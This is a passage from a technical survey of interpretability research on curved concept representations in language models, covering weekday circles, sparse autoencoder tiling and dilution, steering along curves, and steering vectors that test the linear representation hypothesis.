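The direction for Monday detects Monday well but doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Two perpendicular directions together identify every day. Moving one day later is a rotation by about 51°, which adding a fixed vector can't produce.

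The problem is less serious for a curve with two ends. If temperatures lie along a bent line, the steps between successive temperatures add up to the vector from the coldest to the hottest, which is a usable direction for "hotter". However, a 10-degree increase may move the projection onto this direction a lot on one part of the curve and very little on another.

A two-dimensional shape could also be two ordinary features that happen to appear together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. The coordinates of a full circle are never independent, because fixing the horizontal one leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one. But seven exact points on a circle are reducible under the strict definition, because a straight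 line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the data. The researchers therefore score how close a shape is to being reducible. Of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th for irreducibility.

To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

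This is good evidence that the circle passes information about the day of the week to later layers, but it doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 questions right, about as many as it would get by guessing. Feucht and others have since reported that Llama answers such questions with ordinary base-10 addition.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

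Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the positions between the seven days on the circle are meaningful, which drawing a curve through seven points does not guarantee. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, so the circle may represent continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B and found that clock times moved the weekday activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Most of the variation with clock time lay along a direction almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle.

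They then steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Adding a vector of the same length that pointed from early to late times, with its component along the circle removed, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. So this model has a usable direction for later times of day but none for later days.

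Positions between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentences became less certain, the activations stayed close to the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. The two groups were clearly separate for days two or three apart, but too close together to separate cleanly for neighbouring days, so the test is weakest for the positions between Monday and Tuesday.

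Activations for the same weekday were widely scattered in ordinary web text, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. This scatter made the gaps between days on the circle look filled. The researchers removed the shift by replacing the final weekday of each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracting the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius, leaving seven separate clusters.

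These results suggest that weekdays are represented as seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. This may be specific to weekdays, which are also discrete in the calendar. The researchers leave continuously varying concepts, such as colour, to future work.

### A dictionary for a circle

Suppose now that a concept does fill a whole circle of radius 1, and that a dictionary has to describe it. Four directions at right angles are enough:

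(1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1)

The point at 30° is (0.87, 0.5), so the first latent is 0.87, the second is 0.5, and the others are zero. Every point on the circle has an exact code with at most two active latents. The dictionary needs directions in opposite pairs because latents can't be negative.

If only one latent may be active, no finite dictionary can reconstruct every point exactly. The best latent is the one whose direction is nearest to the point. If that direction is an angle φ away, the best activation is cos φ and the squared error is sin² φ. With m evenly spaced directions, the error is largest halfway between two neighbours, where φ = π/m and the squared error is sin²(π/m).

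The last column of the table covers a different rule, which requires exact reconstruction and applies an L1 penalty. The two latents on either side of each point then reconstruct it together, and their values add up to as much as 1/cos(π/m).

| Latents | Worst squared error, one active | Average squared error, one active | Largest sum of values, exact code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.182 | 1.41 |
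| 8 | 0.146 | 0.050 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 1.005 |

Under both rules, adding latents always helps, and the dictionary keeps dividing the circle into smaller arcs, an effect called tiling. Adding latents beyond four stops helping only if two can be active at once without a penalty.

Rotating the whole set of directions by 10° gives different latents with exactly the same errors. Chance in training therefore sets the boundaries between neighbouring latents, which may be one reason why dictionaries depend on their random starting values (Section 5). If the years lay along such a curve, one run might have a latent for 1940–1949 and another might have one for 1936–1945. A label such as "the 1940s" could then predict the first latent perfectly even if the network itself had no boundary at 1940.

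The arrangement of latents is not arbitrary if the activations sit at seven points, one for each day. A dictionary with seven latents, one active at a time, can then fit them perfectly with one direction through each day, and rotating those directions would make the fit worse. Tiling therefore leaves the boundaries between latents undetermined only where the network's own representation has no boundaries.

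### Capture, tiling and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) generalise this example. In their model, an activation is a sum of points, each from a different curve or surface, and only a few curves or surfaces contribute to any one activation. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which each curve is a straight ray from the origin.

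Suppose a curve lies in a subspace with k dimensions, so that k = 2 for a circle. A dictionary captures the curve to within ε if one fixed group of at most k latents satisfies

‖x − (f₁u₁ + … + fₖuₖ)‖ ≤ ε

for every activation x on the curve. The values change along the curve, but the latents that produce them stay the same. A researcher could then treat the group as a small set of coordinates for the concept.

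Bhalla and colleagues prove that three conditions together guarantee capture. A set of k directions in the dictionary must span the subspace, the reconstruction error on the curve must be small, and the dot product of any two directions in the dictionary must have an absolute value below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, where k = 2, this limit is ⅓.

The proof replaces the trained encoder with a search that adds one direction at a time and may give that direction a negative value. Ordinary latents can't be negative, so two of them reach less than half of a circle around the origin. A constant offset could make all the values positive, but the dictionary would have to cancel the offset on every input without the concept. The four directions in the example above also fall outside the theorem, because opposite directions have a dot product of −1. The theorem therefore describes an ideal, and experiments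 are needed to determine whether real autoencoders come near it.

A dictionary that doesn't capture a curve can still reconstruct it by tiling, which means using different latents for different regions of the curve. The paper distinguishes two kinds of tiling. In shattering, each region has its own latent and few latents fire together, as in the circle covered by eight latents, with one active at a time. In dilution, several latents fire on each region, and the set of active latents changes gradually along the curve. Dilution uses many more latents than the subspace has dimensions.

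To see which of these happens in practice, the researchers trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents each, and tested them on nine concepts, including temperature, age, colour, dates and political bias. For each concept, they picked latents one at a time, choosing whichever explained the most remaining variation. The explained variation kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the concept occupied, so none of the autoencoders had captured the curves in a compact group of latents. The researchers conclude that current autoencoders mostly dilute the curves.

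Individual latents responded to limited parts of a concept. On the weekday prompts, each responded mainly to one day, as expected if the activations form seven clusters. On the year prompts, many latents responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade. The ten-year pattern may reflect how years are written more than time, because Llama 3 splits "1987" into the tokens "198" and "7", and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token. A latent that fires on years ending in 7 would then be an ordinary digit latent rather than one of a set that tiles a curve of years.

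The paper also compares dictionaries from different autoencoders. Their individual latents matched poorly, but their codes for activations from a single curve agreed well. This fits the idea that the dictionaries divide the same shape into different pieces. The evidence is limited, though, because any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well has to preserve their arrangement.

### Steering along a curve

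If a curve represents a concept, moving an activation along it should change the concept's value. Bhalla and colleagues divided each curve into 5–10 sections, averaged the activations in each, and moved a prompt's activation from one average to the next in small steps. For a prompt about the temperature outside, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly and in the expected order.

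So the positions of the averages affect the output, but the smoothness is weak evidence about what lies between them. A network's output probabilities usually change gradually under small enough changes in its activations, even between two unrelated states. When Gupta and colleagues moved Llama's activation around the weekday circle, the output changed smoothly at layer 28 of 32 but in steps at layer 2, with little movement near each day and rapid movement in between. After layer 2, more layers remained that could sort the intermediate positions into days. A smooth response at layer 19 is therefore compatible with separate weekdays, though for temperature a continuum is more plausible.

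Following the curve can still be better than following a straight line. The straight path from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the circle's centre, while the path through Tuesday and Wednesday stays near its edge. An activation near the centre has a weak signal for every day, so halfway along the straight path the model would have little information about the day.

A similar problem arises when researchers steer with one latent from a tiled curve. Its direction points towards one region of the curve, so adding more and more of it moves the activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why steering with single latents often works badly.

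### Finding latents that belong together

If a concept is spread over many latents, researchers need to find the whole group. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by decoder direction, which works when latents for neighbouring values of the concept point in similar directions. But two latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and latents that capture a subspace may be perpendicular to each other.

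Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they fire. They record each latent i as sᵢ = 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, originally a model of magnets, to the resulting patterns:

p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j fire together more often than the rest of the model predicts, and negative if they do so less often. Couplings should be positive between latents that capture a curve, negative between latents that shatter it, and mixed in the case of dilution. Strong couplings of either sign therefore suggest that latents belong together.

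In a test on nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the couplings separated the concepts clearly, but decoder similarity did not. A simple measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, also worked well. Applied to a whole dictionary without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

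A strong negative coupling doesn't show that a concept is continuous. Latents for French, German and Korean would also rarely be active together, even though the languages need not lie along a curve. The researchers therefore check whether each group's codes vary along only a few dimensions. They describe the method as the best available workaround and expect it to be unreliable when latents respond to several things at once.

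### The shapes each autoencoder can separate

The type of autoencoder also affects how it divides a concept. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show this by working out the region of activation space in which a latent can fire:

| Type | Where a latent fires | Can follow curved boundaries | Suits concepts of different dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | One side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
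| JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| TopK | A range of angles | To some extent | No |

All three types can handle seven points on a circle, because a straight line can separate any one day from the other six. But if the activations also vary in length, for instance because some texts mention the day more clearly than others, a Monday activation of length 0.5 lies halfway between a Tuesday and a Sunday activation, each of length 0.8. Any straight boundary that includes this Monday also includes the Tuesday or the Sunday, so a ReLU latent working in this plane can't fire on every Monday and only on Mondays. A TopK autoencoder with one active latent can separate the days, because the largest reading always belongs to the nearest direction, whatever the activation's length.

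TopK activates a fixed number of latents (Section 4), so it is poorly suited to concepts that differ in dimension. Hindupur and colleagues found, in toy data and real activations, that autoencoders missed concepts that violated the autoencoders' assumptions. They designed a new autoencoder, SpaDE, to handle curved boundaries and varying dimensions.

SpaDE also relies on an assumption about geometry. Bhalla and colleagues class it with dictionaries whose entries are points instead of directions, and which reconstruct an activation as a weighted average of nearby points. They prove that such a dictionary can't separate curves that are added together. Suppose an activation combines one of seven days with one of ten temperature bands. A dictionary of directions can represent every combination with 17 latents, one for each day and each band, but a dictionary of points needs up to 70 because each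 point stands for a particular combination, such as a cold Wednesday.

Two autoencoders may divide the same activations differently because of their design. When Bhalla and colleagues mapped the regions covered by latents for weekdays, latents from TopK autoencoders divided the space by angle, while latents from autoencoders with an L1 penalty divided it with straight boundaries. These patterns are not evidence of how the network itself divides the week.

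### Whether curves crowd out rare features

Every latent that refines a common curve is unavailable for something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked how much of a dictionary this could use up. They treat training as a choice of how many latents, nᵢ, to assign to each feature i, so as to minimise the sum of

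pᵢ × Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the feature occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the remaining loss on those inputs. A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent, and further latents bring no benefit. On a curve, the loss can keep falling.

When the circle has m latents, with one active at a time, its average error is about 3.3/m², and adding another lowers it by about 6.6/m³. Suppose the circle occurs on a tenth of inputs and a rare on-or-off feature of strength 1 occurs on one in 10,000. Giving the rare feature its first latent lowers the average loss by 0.0001. Each latent added to the circle lowers the loss by more than this until the circle has 19, so the loss is lowest if the circle gets 19 latents before the rare feature gets one. If the rare feature occurred on one input in ten million, the circle would get about 187 first.

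That is modest for a dictionary with millions of latents, but the number depends on how fast the loss falls. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a curve or surface with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features a dictionary finds grows in proportion to its size, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

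N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds only about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, most of the latents in a dictionary of 100 million went to a single common surface, and the dictionary found only 3 million features.

For the circle with one active latent, β is 2, well above the α of 0.5 in that simulation. The same geometry gives β = 2/D for a surface with D dimensions, because halving the spacing in every direction takes many more latents as D grows. Crowding would then become a problem above four dimensions, where β falls below α. Curves such as weekdays or years are therefore less likely to cause crowding than concepts that vary in many ways at once.

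Nobody knows α or β for a language model, and Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real dictionaries have this problem. They also found a case where tiling stops. When they trained ReLU autoencoders on points whose distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, adding latents soon stopped reducing the loss. The weak Monday in the previous example suggests why. A flat boundary that cuts off a narrow arc at one distance from the centre cuts off a wide arc, or none, at another.

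This reassurance may not apply to TopK latents, which divide the plane by angle, so differences in length would not prevent them from tiling it. It may not apply to the weekday activations in GPT-2 either. They formed something closer to a cone than a flat ring, with their height along a third direction growing with the radius. On a cone, a ReLU latent can subtract a multiple of the height from its reading and so fire on the same narrow arc at every length. Tests on cones, with several types of autoencoder, would be more informative about real dictionaries.

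### One vector that steers for four tasks

The difficulty so far has been that some concepts need several directions. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises a problem for single directions. Its November 2026 experiments concern the two properties that Olah separated (Section 1): intensity as scaling and composition as addition.

In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train one steering vector v together with four strengths. Adding v at each strength steered a language model towards only one task, such as giving answers with negative sentiment, and the task was different for each strength. This would be impossible if a longer vector simply meant more of the same feature.

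In the second, he trained two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task. Adding both at once steered it toward a third, unrelated task. If the vectors' effects were additive, the model should have shown both original behaviours.

Later layers can produce both effects with very simple operations. For the first, let s be the strength along one direction, and let three neurons with a ReLU each contribute to an output:

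ReLU(s) − 2 × ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 2)

This output is 1 at s = 1 and 0 from s = 2 onwards. Replacing s with s − 2 gives a second output that is 0 at s = 1 and 1 at s = 3. One direction then controls two behaviours at two strengths. For the second effect, let a and b be the strengths along two perpendicular directions:

| Added vector | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
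| First (a = 1, b = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second (a = 0, b = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both (a = 1, b = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Language models contain a great many such neurons, and gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for a vector that activates the right combination of them. It is perhaps unsurprising that suitable vectors exist. Hewitt found them in ordinary language models, for the kinds of tasks researchers use to test steering.

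### Are the trained vectors natural?

One objection is that the linear representation hypothesis describes vectors that a network produces when it reads text, whereas Hewitt's vectors came from an optimiser that could choose any vectors that produced the required output. These vectors may put the network into states that no text would, and its behaviour in those states does not necessarily show how it represents anything.

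Hewitt anticipates this and disagrees. He sees no reason to regard a difference in means or a dictionary direction as more natural than a vector trained by gradient descent. He argues that an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is itself an odd object, and that trained vectors steer better and damage the text less. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

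His point about steering quality is weaker than his point about averages, because a vector can steer well through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed this with directions trained to change an answer (Section 8). Adding the difference in means between cats and dogs to a car's activation also gave an activation that no input produced (Section 3), which supports his point about averages.

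Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives some further support to the view that a vector can steer a model without matching the concept's feature. Shukla decomposed vectors for 950 concepts, produced by four steering methods, into the latents of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The latent for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not reliably better than chance. But mislabelled latents could produce the same result, as they may have in AxBench (Section 8), the source of many of the concepts. A dictionary trained on whole activations may also decompose differences between activations poorly. The test therefore shows that steering vectors and labelled latents don't match, but not which of them causes the mismatch.

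A steered change could be defined as "natural" if real text produces activations close to the result. Gupta and colleagues checked roughly this for the gaps between weekdays. Researchers could do the same for Hewitt's first vector at all four strengths. If real text produced activations like the steered ones at only one strength, the experiment would be weak evidence about the network's own features. If it did so at all four, the account of intensity as scaling would fail for states the network really uses.

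The answer matters less to someone steering a deployed model, because the model will actually process the steered activation. Halving the strength may not halve the effect, and two vectors that are safe separately may not be safe together, so vectors need testing at the strengths and in the combinations that will be used. Hewitt also warns against relying on simple readouts, but his experiments show less about monitoring, because they tested adding vectors, while a probe only reads activations that the model has produced itself.

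### Curved concepts can still add and scale

The weekday circle and Hewitt's vectors count against different parts of simple versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The circle shows that one feature can need two dimensions, but the weekdays otherwise behave much as Olah's two properties predict. The preceding text mostly moved all seven days by the same vector, which is composition as addition. When a sentence left the day less certain, its activation was at about the same angle but closer to the centre, which is intensity as scaling (Olah's example of scaling was an ambiguous reference to Monday).

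As Olah expected, existing methods can therefore adapt to a circle, for example by using a probe with two outputs or a group of latents. The best evidence that scaling itself can fail in a network's own representations, rather than in vectors a researcher has added, comes from Csordás and others, whom Hewitt cites. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat what they had read. The networks learned to mark an item's position by the size of its vector, in layers like those of an onion, so a longer vector meant a different position and not a stronger feature. The objection about naturalness doesn't apply here, but the networks were small, were trained on an artificial task, and differ in design from current language models.
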